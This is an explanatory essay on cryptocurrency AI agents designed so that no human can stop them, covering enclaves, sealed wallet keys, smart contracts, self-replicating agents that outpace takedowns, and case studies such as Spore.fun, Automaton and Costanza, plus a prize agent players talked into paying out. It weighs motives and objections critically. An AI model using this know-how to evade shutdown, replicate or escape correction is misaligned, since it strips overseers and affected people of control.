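# Building AI agents that no human can stop: the case for, the case against, and the positions between

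## What does it mean to build an agent that no human can stop?

An unstoppable AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do, usually holds its own money, and runs on systems set up so that no single person or organization, including its maker, can halt it. Cryptocurrency developers have been working towards such agents since about 2024. They consider the lack of an off switch an advantage because if nobody can interfere with an agent, users who give it money have less need to trust the people who launched it. Real agents meet this description to varying degrees, depending on which powers their makers have actually given up.

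Most AI agents can be stopped in several ways. An agent is a language model run in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and a record of events so far, the model picks an action, and the software carries it out and feeds back the result. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people who build and study crypto agents, points out that each turn of the loop normally sends a paid request to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The agent's owner can end the program at any moment, and the company can stop the agent at once by banning the account or retiring the model. Open-weight models, whose makers publish the files for anyone to run, remove the model company's control. To remove the control held by the agent's owner and by whoever owns the computer, developers combine four technologies.

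### What each technology takes away

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in sync, each checking every entry. A smart contract is a program on that ledger. All the computers run the same code and reject any result that disagrees, so tampering with one machine doesn't change the outcome. Hu and Rong (2026) explain in *Sovereign Agents* that, as a result, no single party, including the original deployer, can change or end a contract unless its code already grants that power. A contract's author can write in a pause function or a right to replace the code, and can then stop the contract or be persuaded to stop it. Language models need far too much computation for every machine on a blockchain to repeat, so the contract typically holds an agent's funds or rules while the model runs elsewhere.

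That place is often an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. A cloud administrator can ordinarily inspect a customer's program, but not one running inside an enclave. Remote attestation lets outsiders confirm that the program is running in an enclave and matches the published code. The hardware signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the running code, which anyone can compare with the fingerprint of the published code. If the deployer swapped in a different program, the fingerprints would not match.

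Whoever owns the machine that runs an enclave can still unplug it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by university and industry researchers, distinguishes three kinds of guarantee: confidentiality (nobody can look in), integrity (nobody can tamper) and availability (the system stays up). It attributes the first two to enclaves, and treats availability and censorship resistance (no outside party can block a system's operations) as the strengths of blockchains.

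Whoever has a crypto wallet's private key, the secret number that authorises spending, controls the money in it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts these keys with the credentials that programs use on the ordinary web, which a company can narrow or revoke. A private key works like cash, and a completed transfer can't be reversed. If an enclave generates the key and never releases it, only the program inside can sign transactions. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) reserves the word "sovereign" for agents whose deployers can neither extract the key nor sign in the agent's place. The deployer of such an agent can't take its money, and no bank can close its account.

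A decentralised physical infrastructure network (DePIN) is a market in which many independent owners rent out hardware for tokens, so an agent need not depend on a single hosting company. io.net and Render Network do this with graphics processors, and Phala Network adds enclaves, which prevent a machine's owner from seeing what it is running. A cloud company can cut off a customer with one decision, but the owner of a DePIN machine can remove an agent only from that machine. The agent can resume on another if a copy of its memory and keys survives in a form the next enclave can open.

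### Five powers under one name

"Off-switch" can refer to at least five powers a human may have to halt an agent. A human can stop the program; freeze the agent's money, so that it still owns the funds but cannot spend them; take the money, which crypto users call a rug pull when insiders do it to them; change the agent's code or instructions; or cut off the accounts and services it depends on. Different people usually hold these powers, and a design can remove some without affecting the others.

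Heron is a hypothetical trading agent. Its developer runs an open-weight model in an enclave on a DePIN and lets the enclave generate the wallet key. The developer publishes the code and keeps no right to alter it. Users deposit a token that its issuer promises to redeem for dollars. Heron buys market data from a commercial service and posts its trades on a social media account.

| Power | Who would hold it on an ordinary cloud account | Who holds it over Heron |
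|---|---|---|
| Halt the program | The developer, the cloud company, the model company | No one person; each machine owner can stop only what runs on that machine |
| Freeze its money | The bank or broker | The token's issuer, if the token's contract contains a freeze function |
| Take its money | The developer | Nobody, short of breaking the enclave or deceiving the model |
| Change its code or instructions | The developer | Nobody |
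| Cut off accounts and services | The data service, the social media platform | The same companies |

Heron's users have real protection against its developer but none against the data service, which could leave the agent trading on stale prices. If the token's issuer froze their deposits, users could not withdraw them, even though the program would keep running.

Having one of these powers can also give someone another. Suppose the developer had kept the right to edit Heron's instructions in order to make repairs. The developer could then add a line telling the model to send its balance to the developer's wallet, which would defeat the purpose of the sealed key. Halting the agent can also harm its users. If every machine holding Heron's key shut down and no backup existed, the agent would stop and nobody could ever recover its users' deposits.

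### Autonomy, sovereignty and hardness

Hu and Rong separate two properties that are often confused. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent operates without continuous human direction. Sovereignty, in their narrow technical sense, is "the practical absence of unilateral override power over a system's continued existence". An agent on a rented cloud server may trade all year without human instructions and still have no sovereignty, because the cloud company can delete it. A crude program with a few fixed rules can have a great deal of sovereignty if those rules are in a contract that no one can alter. On this account, sovereignty depends on where the agent runs rather than on its intelligence, so the same software would lose its sovereignty if it were moved from a decentralised network to a central cloud.

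The word "unilateral" is important in that definition because people acting together may still be able to override a system that none of them could override alone. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2014) gives an example from Bitcoin in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*. In 2013, one version of the Bitcoin software accepted a block of transactions that another version rejected, and the ledger split into two branches. The operators of the big mining pools, groups that combine computing power to add blocks, met in an online chat and agreed to move to the branch that most users' software accepted. Six hours later it had overtaken the other branch, which was dropped. A claim that no one can stop a system should therefore specify how many people would have to agree to stop it and how quickly they could find each other.

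Hu and Rong divide an agent and the systems beneath it into six layers to locate the powers that people still have over it. The physical layer, at the bottom, consists of cables and data centres, which companies own and national law can reach. The internet protocols above it route traffic around blocked paths. On the blockchain layer, altering a contract against its own rules would take a supermajority of the validators, the computers that confirm transactions. The DePIN layer matches computing jobs to machines, and the TEE layer shields the computation from the machines' owners. The agent layer, at the top, consists of the model, its memory and its keys. Every layer gives the agent some protection, but it is exposed to failure at any of them, so strength in one layer does not make up for weakness in another. The chatbot Truth Terminal, for instance, had its own crypto holdings but depended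 on a social media account that the platform could suspend.

Hu and Rong call the overall resistance of these layers to intervention or collapse "infrastructural hardness", and name six properties that contribute to it:

- decentralisation of execution: how many machines run the computation, and how widely they are spread;
- cryptographic self-custody: whether the agent alone controls its keys, credentials and assets;
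- protocol-mediated governance: whether changing the system's settings takes broad agreement or one party's decision;
- economic resilience: whether the agent has resources to keep running that do not hang on a single provider;
- code immutability: whether anyone can modify the program after launch;
- path dependency: how far earlier choices restrict later changes.

Hardness is a matter of degree, and an agent can be strong on some of the six properties and weak on others. Heron's code is immutable and it holds its own keys, but a bad month of trading could leave it unable to pay for computation. Allen and colleagues observe that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", so anyone assessing an agent has to check each property separately instead of relying on what its makers call it.

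An agent can also become hard to stop by earning and copying, without any enclave. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels. At Level 1 a human sponsor pays the bills, and ending the process or revoking its credentials ends the agent. Level 2 begins when the agent controls its own funds and can expect to break even:

$$E[R] \ge C_{\text{inference}} + C_{\text{tools}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{transactions}} + C_{\text{retries}}$$

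Here $E[R]$ is expected revenue over some period, and the costs cover running the model, outside tools, rented servers, blockchain fees and failed attempts. A solvent agent still runs on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has. At Level 3 the agent rents new servers and starts copies of itself. The copies survive as a group as long as new ones appear faster than people remove them, or $\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$. At Level 4 the agent can also rewrite its own tools and tactics when platforms change their defences.

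Qu and colleagues find that the deployer can still cut off the copies' money if they all draw on one wallet that the deployer shares, but not if each copy has its own. They also concede that, as of April 2026, there was little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods in realistic conditions. But running out of money may not stop an agent for good. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* points out that anyone can revive an agent on a blockchain by sending it a little more money, as long as the chain still runs.

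### Built that way, or escaped

Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of joining AI to cryptocurrency. The phrase could describe an agent that someone launched on purpose or one that broke out of a laboratory. The subject here is the agent launched on purpose. Its deployer knowingly gives up certain powers and has every reason to advertise this, because the agent's appeal to users depends on their being able to check that those powers are gone. An escaped agent, by contrast, has left an environment where its operators meant to keep it, and an agent that resists shutdown works against people who still have, or believe they have, the power to end it.

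To tell these cases apart, we can imagine moving the same model, with the same instructions, to an ordinary cloud account. An agent that persisted only because of enclaves and contracts could then be deleted like any other program, while a model that tends to evade shutdown would still have that tendency. An unstoppable agent doesn't need such a tendency, because a perfectly docile model in a sealed enclave is just as hard to reach.

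The distinction is less clear for agents that copy themselves. In 2014, Buterin gave the computer virus as his example of an autonomous agent that already existed, since it spreads from machine to machine without deliberate human action. A virus's author releases it on purpose, but the owners of the machines never agreed to run it. The self-copying agents of Qu and colleagues rent their servers, so the server owners are paid and are in a different position from a virus's victims, at least until they want the agent gone.

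### Forerunners

Bitcoin enthusiasts developed the idea about a decade before language models could carry it out. According to the Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent*, a forum user called julz first described programs that live on their Bitcoin earnings in a 2011 discussion, where the developer Gregory Maxwell also worked out an example. Maxwell (2011), in *StorJ*, imagined a file-storage service that charges by the day and uses its profits to start copies of itself on other servers. Each copy at first pays its parent a share of its earnings. Once the copy has proved itself, the parent gives up control, and the copy runs with no human in charge. Maxwell acknowledged that AI wasn't good enough for the program to find new hosting companies itself, so it would have to buy scripts containing that knowledge from people.

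Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer who had worked at Google, took up the theme in a talk at Edinburgh's Turing Festival on 23 August 2013. *The Future of Money* (Duivestein, 2014) recorded the talk soon afterwards. His best-known illustration was a taxi that owns itself. In the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, Hearn describes driverless cars that charge fares, hire programmers to improve their software and pool their money to order new cars from the factory. A car that could not cover its costs would run out of fuel and be sent for salvage. He offered this as a thought experiment. He argued that customers who deal with such a machine run no risk of being swindled, because a computer can prove to a stranger what software it is running. Developers of unstoppable agents now make the same argument. David Bailey, a car-industry specialist at Aston Business School, told the BBC that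 big fleets would undercut the self-owned cars.

In *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, Buterin (2013) proposed a company managed by code and asked "what is stopping the owner of that machine from shutting the whole thing down", or from rewriting the program to steal its money. His answer was to spread the computation over many machines and split the private key among them. A method called Shamir's Secret Sharing can divide a secret into 1,000 pieces so that any 501 recover it and any 500 reveal nothing, and the machines can sign a payment jointly without assembling the key. The work grows with the cube of the number of machines, from about 1,000 steps for ten machines to a billion for 1,000.

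Splitting the key also did not settle who was in control. Buterin (2013), in *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2*, warned that an attacker could pose as several thousand servers, join the network with all of them, and empty the wallet once they formed a majority. Relying on outside services was a second weakness, because a request to buy something online has to be assembled in full on some machine, whose owner can then see any password in it. Services also change or disappear, and Buterin saw no remedy for that except human help.

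An enclave keeps the password hidden by assembling the request in memory that the owner cannot read. The Bitcoin Wiki page already outlines this arrangement. A new copy of an agent creates its key in a protected part of the processor, and its parent checks a remote attestation before sending any money. The page recommends this for sums that are "not extremely large", because a thief could still tamper with the chip. It is concerned with guarding against a dishonest host, while today's designs use the same protection against the deployer as well.

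By May 2014 Buterin was trying to sort out the terminology. "Decentralised autonomous corporation" had come into common use only the year before, according to the glossary entry *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, and described an entity that paid dividends on tradable shares. Buterin preferred the broader "decentralised autonomous organisation", or DAO, which he summed up as "automation at the center, humans at the edges", meaning that code makes the decisions and hires people to do what it cannot. Today the term usually means a body whose members vote on how to govern shared funds, with code carrying out the votes. In his scheme, an autonomous agent went further than the corporation or the DAO, since no human needs to know that it exists.

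Hearn (2015) stated the ambition most bluntly in *Fight for the right to be ruled by machines*, a talk set in a future where people no longer trust one another with critical systems: "New infrastructures are being designed to remove power from the people who designed them." Buterin has since objected to one such design, an AI agent that could support itself financially, improve itself and replicate. A developer known as Sigil announced it in February 2026, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. "Lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs is not a good thing", Buterin replied, adding that more powerful AI would raise the risk of an irreversible outcome hostile to humans. The earlier designs still depended on people, so his objection is less of a reversal than it looks. The DAO he described in 2014 could not work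 without them, and Maxwell's file service had to buy from humans the judgement that its code lacked. A language model can now supply some of that judgement.

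## Which agents have been built this way, and could anyone still stop them?

Developers have launched thousands of crypto agents since 2024. Hu and colleagues put their combined market value at $10 billion by December 2024, based on the price of the tokens attached to them rather than their earnings. Six agents launched between 2024 and 2026 show how differently developers have approached giving up control. Most still depended on a person or company that could stop them.

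### Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher and artist, started the chatbot Truth Terminal on 17 June 2024 as performance art. It posted provocative and absurd messages on X and attracted a large following. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin after it asked for funding. The chatbot is associated with GOAT, a memecoin (a token that people trade mainly as a joke or a gamble). GOAT's valuation peaked at $1 billion in December 2024.

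Accounts differ on how much the chatbot did for itself, and even on who created the coin. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) credits the chatbot with issuing it. *Sovereign Agents*, also by Hu and Rong, attributes it to the chatbot's supporters, as do Hu and colleagues.

The more important disagreement is about who published the posts. Hu and colleagues describe a chatbot that managed its own X account and crypto wallet independently. According to Nous Research, an AI company that helped build a rival agent, a person pasted the model's answers into X by hand, and Ayrey had access to the account and the wallet's private key. These descriptions are partly compatible, since the model could have written every post while a human decided whether to publish it. Nous Research had a reason to stress the human's role, because its engineers were promoting an alternative. But Ayrey also considered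 putting the agent's assets in a charitable trust, which would make sense only if he controlled them.

Ayrey therefore seems to have kept every power over Truth Terminal that the maker of an ordinary chatbot has. X could also suspend the account. Hu and colleagues found that supporters trusted the chatbot because they believed no human operator was there to manipulate it. In practice they were relying on Ayrey's restraint, which they could not check.

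### tee_hee_he

Later in 2024, engineers from Nous Research and Flashbots, a research organisation that works on Ethereum, built tee_hee_he, a bot that posted on X every thirty minutes. It was a stunt meant only to prove that no human was writing the posts.

Giving the bot exclusive control of a wallet was easy because an enclave could generate the key. The X account was harder because whoever sets up an account knows its password and can usually recover the account by email or phone even after the password changes. The engineers therefore gave the account and its email address to the program in the enclave. The program replaced both passwords and removed the other ways to regain access. The enclave then produced a remote attestation that included the account's name, as proof that the published program had sole control of the account.

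The engineers disclosed the powers they had kept. Seven days after launch, the program would reveal the account's credentials to them, so they could recover the account or pass it to another agent. The bot also ran on a single machine, which they could unplug at any time. The language model ran outside the enclave. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to model providers, and the engineers acknowledged that they were trusting OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. A dishonest provider could have written the posts itself without changing anything the attestation covered.

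Hu and colleagues cite tee_hee_he as a demonstration of verifiable autonomy and economic self-sustainability, but its makers' description gives little support for the economic claim. They mention a wallet that can send and receive ether, Ethereum's currency, but no source of income, and they say the bot has no connection to any token.

### Freysa

Freysa, an agent launched in late 2024, controlled only whether to pay out a pool of prize money, and players sent it messages to try to persuade it to pay. Hu and Rong report that its decisions were binding and that humans could override them only by persuading it. They consider its sovereignty real but limited to the prize pool, so they do not claim that no one could halt the program or change its instructions.

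Within that narrow limit, the game made a weakness of sealed wallets its main attraction. Sealing an agent's wallet protects it from the agent's maker, but not from someone who talks the model into a transfer. Players won Freysa by doing exactly that, which on a trading agent like Heron would mean robbing the users. The prize was credible because the makers couldn't reverse a payment, but this also meant that the money's safety depended on the model resisting persuasion.

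### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and his team at Phala Network, the company behind a market for enclave computing, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Each agent creates its own memecoin when it starts, promotes the coin on X, and uses the proceeds to rent computing from Phala's network. If the coin's total value reaches $500,000, the agent can start "children", which are copies of itself with random changes to settings such as how often it posts. The agent shuts down if its coin doesn't reach that value by a deadline, such as 14 days.

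The rules give humans few ways to collect an agent's money. Hu and Rong report that money left in a dead agent's wallet goes into a communal treasury, whereas *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) says it returns to the parent agent. People who hold the parent's token vote on proposals about the children's characteristics and purpose, so they can influence the next generation, but the vote gives them no control over an agent that is already running.

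For their case study, Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts by the original agent between January and April 2025, traced transactions on the Solana blockchain, and held two interviews with core developers. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, followed by generations of six, four and one. By 18 May 2025, all thirteen descendants were dead and only the original was still running, with a coin valued at $1.1 million and about $114,000 in its wallet.

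The developers intervened several times, although Phala's publicity for the project promises evolution "without human intervention". Their main problem was "snipers", traders and bots that watched the wallets used to fund new launches and bought up each coin the moment it appeared. Snipers wiped out the first generation of launches, so the developers spread the money across seven candidate coins and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers, who had put money into the other candidates, complained of a "pre-announced rug". The developers then wrote a version in which the agent cancelled any launch with a suspicious pattern of buying and published the coin's address only once the buying looked genuine. Hu and Rong consider these changes crucial to the survival of later generations.

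After a developer proposed letting the community contribute traits to the next generation of agents, the model running Adam produced a post rejecting human involvement, while the model running Eve produced one welcoming it. The two agents had identical code, and Hu and Rong attribute the difference to what each had stored from its conversations on X. Tong then set separate rules for their descendants, with no protection from snipers for Adam's and limits on individual contributions for Eve's. So the developers could still change the code, at least for agents that had not yet started. Outsiders could also distort a running agent's memory by flooding it with messages.

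It is less clear whether the developers could halt a running agent. In their 2025 case study, Hu and Rong write that a developers' "kill switch" could end any agent at will. A year later, in *Sovereign Agents*, they describe Spore.fun as close to maximally sovereign and write that even its original developers could neither end an agent nor reach its keys. The switch may have been automatic. A developer told Hu and colleagues that his team had added a rule that makes the server stop running an agent after its coin has done badly for two weeks. Such a rule would fit the later description, but it would not let the developers stop an agent "at will".

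The 2025 account deserves more weight on this point because it comes from a detailed study that included interviews with the developers, while the 2026 paper mentions Spore.fun briefly to illustrate a concept. If the team added its rule after launch, it could presumably have added others. The developers may still have given up the power to take an agent's money, since they might have been able to shut down an enclave but not read the key inside it.

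That protection depends on the hardware. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) says that users of Spore.fun's agents ultimately have to trust the hardware vendor, and names Intel and Phala. It also lists among the remaining risks attacks like Foreshadow, which extracted secrets from Intel's enclaves. Someone who carried out such an attack could copy an agent's key and empty its wallet.

X had power over Spore.fun even without access to the enclave. Hu and Rong note that X limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and since April 2025 has banned "inauthentic" accounts and behaviour. The original agent posted over 16,000 replies to other users, and X could end those conversations. An agent cut off from X would keep its wallet and its program but lose the audience that bought its coin, and therefore the income that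 paid for its computing.

### Automaton

Sigil Wen's Automaton is the self-replicating agent that Buterin objected to in February 2026. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) describes Wen's larger ambition, an internet he calls "Web4", in which AI agents earn money and pay their own costs without waiting for human approval.

An Automaton creates an Ethereum wallet when it first runs, then runs at intervals to check its balance and look for work. As the balance falls, it moves from a normal state to a low-resource one and then a critical one, cutting its activity each time, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. It buys services through x402, a payment method for machines that doesn't require a person to open an account or approve the purchase. A server answers the agent's request with a price, the agent signs a payment in a stablecoin (a token that its issuer aims to keep at a fixed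 value, usually one dollar), and the server delivers the service.

The agent can also edit its own code, install tools and start new copies, giving each one money and instructions. Wen's safeguards include activity logs, a record of every version of the code, files that the agent may not change, and limits on how often it can act. Wu Shuo Blockchain argues that independent auditors need to test whether these measures would still work if an attacker tricked the model or planted malicious code in a tool it installs.

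An agent isn't unstoppable just because it pays its own expenses. Allen and colleagues point out that software could already make payments through centralised financial services, and that a wallet does not make an agent independent of whoever runs its model.

Automaton relied on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which is why Buterin disputed that it was self-sovereign. It also got its computing through a platform called Conway. Any of these suppliers could refuse to serve it. Copying itself would be of limited help, because the copies would need the same suppliers. For a self-copying agent to survive, according to Qu and colleagues, new copies must appear faster than people remove old ones, which is hard when a single decision can remove every copy at once.

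An Automaton could run out of money before anyone chose to stop it. Wu Shuo Blockchain relays doubts from the news site Cybernews that the agent could earn a steady income without human help. Denis Romanovskiy, chief AI officer at the software company Softswiss, accepted that such an agent might complete some paid tasks, but thought weaknesses in planning, memory and tool use still ruled out reliable work without supervision. In that case, an Automaton would keep running only as long as people were willing to top up its wallet.

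### Costanza

Andrew Russell's agent Costanza, which he presented in 2026 after a couple of months' work, goes furthest towards removing the suppliers. *Costanza*, which Russell posted as aruss, describes an agent that runs as a smart contract on Base, a blockchain launched by the exchange Coinbase. Russell writes, "He has no operator; not even I can turn him off".

The contract holds the agent's money but cannot run a language model, so it hires strangers to run one. In each round it offers a payment, and bidders compete to do the job for the lowest price. The winner runs Hermes 4 70B, an open-weight model, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip that both have enclave protection, and sends the model's output to the contract with an attestation. The contract checks the attestation, carries out the decision and pays the winner. The possible decisions are to donate money, invest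 it, adjust referral commissions, or do nothing.

This arrangement avoids several weaknesses of the earlier agents. If one bidder refuses to run the model, another can take the job, so the agent doesn't depend on any particular machine. No company can withdraw the model, and the bidder can't substitute a different decision without breaking the enclave. Because the agent acts by moving money on the blockchain, a ban from a social media platform would not stop it.

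Russell has given up his power to stop the agent only if the contract contains no pause function and no right to replace the code. Even then, Costanza still needs three things from other people. It needs money to pay bidders, though anyone could send it more. It needs Base to keep accepting its transactions, so whoever could halt that blockchain could halt the agent along with everything else on it. It also needs attestations that its contract recognises, so it depends on Intel and Nvidia. If those companies changed how their chips sign attestations, the contract might reject every new answer, and nobody could repair it because the code that locks Russell out locks out everyone else too.

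### What the remaining powers have in common

One developer told Hu and colleagues that an agent with all its logic in smart contracts would be hard to stop without pausing the whole network, but that most of today's agents collapse "when you cut off data feeds or API access". (An API lets one program request a service from another.) A manager at a crypto finance company similarly said that the models are not on the blockchain and that agents deal with people on centralised platforms. These are the opinions of two people in a study of thirteen interviews, but they fit tee_hee_he, Spore.fun and Automaton, which each needed at least one outside company to function.

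Makers have found it easier to give up control of an agent's money than to make the agent independent of outside companies, because a private key, unlike an X account or access to a commercial model, works without any company's continued consent. Costanza avoids much of this dependence because it can take only four actions, at set intervals. Automaton can write code, rent servers and buy whatever its suppliers will sell, and each of those abilities gives someone else a way to interfere. A versatile agent that no one could interfere with would be far harder to build than either of them.

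The technology does not determine who controls an agent. The developer who described Spore.fun's stop rule also said that his company's key-management system can put updates under the control of one person's key, a multisig (which needs several people's signatures) or a DAO vote. Two agents could therefore run in identical enclaves with only one of them under a single person's control. The powers that remained in each of the six cases were as follows.

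| Agent | Halt the program | Freeze its money | Take its money | Change its code or instructions | Cut off accounts and services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey | Ayrey, who had the key | Ayrey | Ayrey | X |
| tee_hee_he | Its makers, by unplugging one machine | Its makers, by the same means | Nobody, short of breaking the enclave | Nobody while it ran | X and OpenRouter; its makers after seven days |
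| Freysa | Outside the claim of sovereignty | Outside the claim | A player who persuaded the model | Outside the claim | Outside the claim |
| Spore.fun | Its developers, according to the 2025 study; nobody, according to the 2026 paper | Whoever could halt the program | Nobody, short of breaking the enclave | Its developers, at least for new generations | X |
| Automaton | The companies supplying its computing and models | The stablecoin's issuer, if the token has a freeze function | Anyone who obtained the wallet key | The agent itself, apart from protected files | The same suppliers |
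| Costanza | Nobody acting alone, if Russell's claim holds; whoever could halt Base | The issuer of any token it holds that has a freeze function | Nobody, if the claim holds and the enclaves are secure | Nobody, if the claim holds | Intel and Nvidia, through attestation |

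## Why do some developers want agents that even they cannot stop?

A developer who gives up every power over an agent also loses the chance to repair it. The best evidence on why anyone would want to do this is an interview study by Hu and colleagues. They interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying decentralised agents, by audio call, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They recruited participants by emailing known developers and asking interviewees to suggest others (snowball sampling). They also transcribed ten public recordings of between 17 and 56 minutes. Eight of these came from the Agentic Ethereum 2025 summit, where the speakers included Buterin and Shaw Walters, co-founder of the agent-building toolkit ElizaOS. One researcher drew up topic labels, checked them with colleagues and applied them to every transcript, and the team then grouped the labels into themes.

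The main motive Hu and colleagues identified was trust. Some participants trusted machines more than people. "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do", said a developer at a decentralised cloud provider, although Hu and colleagues list deception among the known faults of language models. Others trusted enclaves, or distrusted centralised systems because they concentrate power. The creator of a blockchain social app valued persistence: "People come and go, but an agent can keep executing the policy." Hu and colleagues also name privacy, censorship resistance and community ownership as motives, but the participants they quote mostly give reasons related to trust.

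Thirteen interviews are enough to show that some builders hold these motives, but not how common each motive is among the makers of thousands of agents. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, snowball sampling tends to bring in people with similar backgrounds, and many developers keep their contact details private. The study also leaves out people who considered building such an agent and decided against it, as well as ordinary users, even though participants offered explanations of what makes users trust an agent. Five of the thirteen worked for companies that supply decentralised computing or other infrastructure and would gain customers if the idea spread. The questions may also have influenced the answers, since one asked what role trust and privacy played in the decision to deploy an agent, while none of the prepared questions mentioned censorship. The prominence of trust in the interviews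 is therefore weak evidence that it matters more to builders than the other motives do.

The commercial interest is clearest in Phala Network's *Real Code for Real dAGI* (2025), which has a chapter headed "The End Game is Unruggable AI Agents". Phala, which rents out enclaves, argues that people can confidently send money to a smart contract but take a serious risk sending it to an AI agent, and that running the agent in an enclave would close this gap. Investors in AI startups could then rely on "cryptographically guaranteed execution" instead of human promises. The argument is mainly about theft by insiders, and it gives startups a financial reason to surrender control, since strangers may be more willing to fund them. Developers also have reasons that don't depend on attracting money.

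### Resisting censors

Allen and colleagues describe crypto as partly a cultural movement whose members want to build without asking permission and avoid depending on trusted intermediaries. They trace it to the "cypherpunk" tradition, which also produced end-to-end encrypted messaging and the file-sharing system BitTorrent. The *EF Mandate* commits the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, to similar values. It lists censorship resistance first among four properties that Ethereum must keep, followed by open source, privacy and security. When the board released the mandate on 13 March 2026, it explained in *The Promise of Ethereum* (2026) that the document was mainly for the Foundation itself, setting out what it must do and refuse to do. In June the Ethereum Foundation (2026) announced that it had finished a months-long reorganisation to put the mandate into effect.

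For agents, the argument is most persuasive when the state is the threat. Imagine an agent that copies articles from banned newspapers onto new servers and pays for the hosting with readers' donations. The police could arrest a deployer who was able to shut it down and demand that they do so. If the deployer had no such power, an arrest would not silence the newspapers, and the police would have less reason to make one. Private companies can also stop an agent. Qu and colleagues note that many of the risks to agents now in use come from platforms that suspend accounts, restrict access or change their policies.

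However, if censors cannot stop an agent, courts cannot either. If the newspaper agent published a private person's medical records, a judge could not make it take them down. The creator of the social app told Hu and colleagues that agents there had already published content that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete. The protection may also fail against a determined state. According to Allen and colleagues, Circle and Tether, which issue the stablecoins USDC and USDT, freeze tokens in response to sanctions. A government could therefore cut off the newspaper agent's donations without finding its deployer. The agent could hold ether instead, but a fall in ether's price might then leave it unable to pay for its servers.

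The mandate gives less support to unstoppable agents than its emphasis on censorship resistance suggests. Its first principle gives users "the final say" over their own agents, which supports an agent that only its user can stop. A user who cannot stop their own agent no longer has the final say over it. A defender might answer that users can freely choose to give up the off-switch, but that choice also affects everyone the agent later deals with, and they had no part in it.

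### Carrying on when the maker leaves

Software often stops working because the company behind it has folded or lost interest. According to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Declares Web3 Vision Realized, Blasts “Corposlop” Software* (2026), Buterin called on developers in January 2026 to build "hammers", tools that people buy once and that never stop working. He contrasted them with "corposlop", corporate software that spies on its users, charges subscriptions and can be disabled remotely. An application passes his "walkaway test" if it still works fully after its developers have disappeared. He gave Fileverse, a decentralised document workspace, as an example.

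Under the mandate, Ethereum should likewise be able to continue without the Foundation. Blockchain Commons, which works on digital identity and broadly supports the mandate, points out that the Foundation's executive leadership had changed twice in twelve months, and that an institution's commitment to a technological goal rarely outlasts the people who first expressed it. This is a good reason to build continuity into the technology. For example, a charity might want an agent to pay scholarships for twenty years under a published policy, even if the founders quarrel or die.

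But an agent can outlive its maker and still have an off-switch, so the need for continuity is a much weaker reason to take the off-switch away from everyone than to take it away from the maker. In March 2026, Buterin used the phrase "sanctuary technologies" for free, open-source tools that help people withstand outside pressure. His examples included open-weight models running on a user's own machine. The user can close such a model at any time. The scholarship agent would pass the walkaway test if its founders could all leave without affecting it, even if trustees could still shut it down.

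An agent also needs more upkeep than a document editor. Schools close, tax rules change, and applicants learn which stories persuade the model. Hu and Rong judged in their case study of Spore.fun that the developers' repairs were crucial to the survival of later generations of agents. If no one can make repairs, a scholarship agent may do its job badly for years.

### Keeping AI out of a few hands

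A few companies train the most capable models and decide who may use them, for what, and when to retire them. Some crypto developers see decentralised agents as a way to limit that power. When Buterin announced the mandate, he wrote that Ethereum should ensure "no single person, organization or ideology's victory in cyberspace can be total", according to Blockchain Commons. Hu and colleagues use the phrase "intelligence as commons" for the related hope that agents would serve as a shared resource for a community. Such agents might moderate a DAO without taking bribes, manage pooled investments, or play characters in a blockchain game without favouring its owner.

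Phala goes further, claiming that decentralised AI "may be humanity's best hope to prevent AI from dominating our future". In support, it cites the secrecy with which OpenAI and Google train their models and the high price of access to chips. Those are complaints about who builds AI and how, and Phala doesn't explain why an AI system would be less likely to dominate people if they could not switch it off.

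Running an agent across many machines does not distribute the power to create its model. Phala demonstrated training inside an enclave by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on an Nvidia H200 chip. Phala concedes that training a model across scattered chips still performs poorly. A commons of agents would therefore depend, for now, on large companies continuing to publish capable models. Those companies do give up some control when they publish, since they cannot take back copies that other people already have.

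A commons also needs people to govern it. DeepGov, a project described in a talk that Hu and colleagues studied, uses "AI politicians" to help communities decide how to spend shared funds. Members can see how each AI politician is configured, rerun its predictions and trace every edit to its constitution. The project keeps "humans at the steering wheel", so it offers this transparency without removing human control. If members could neither change nor stop the AI politicians, they might have even less power over them than customers have over a company, because customers can at least complain to someone who can act.

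Communities have had limited success in governing AI so far. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, in which Anthropic took part, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for training a model. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles. Allen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI companies have explored such methods but not meaningfully adopted them, and they see little incentive for the companies to share control.

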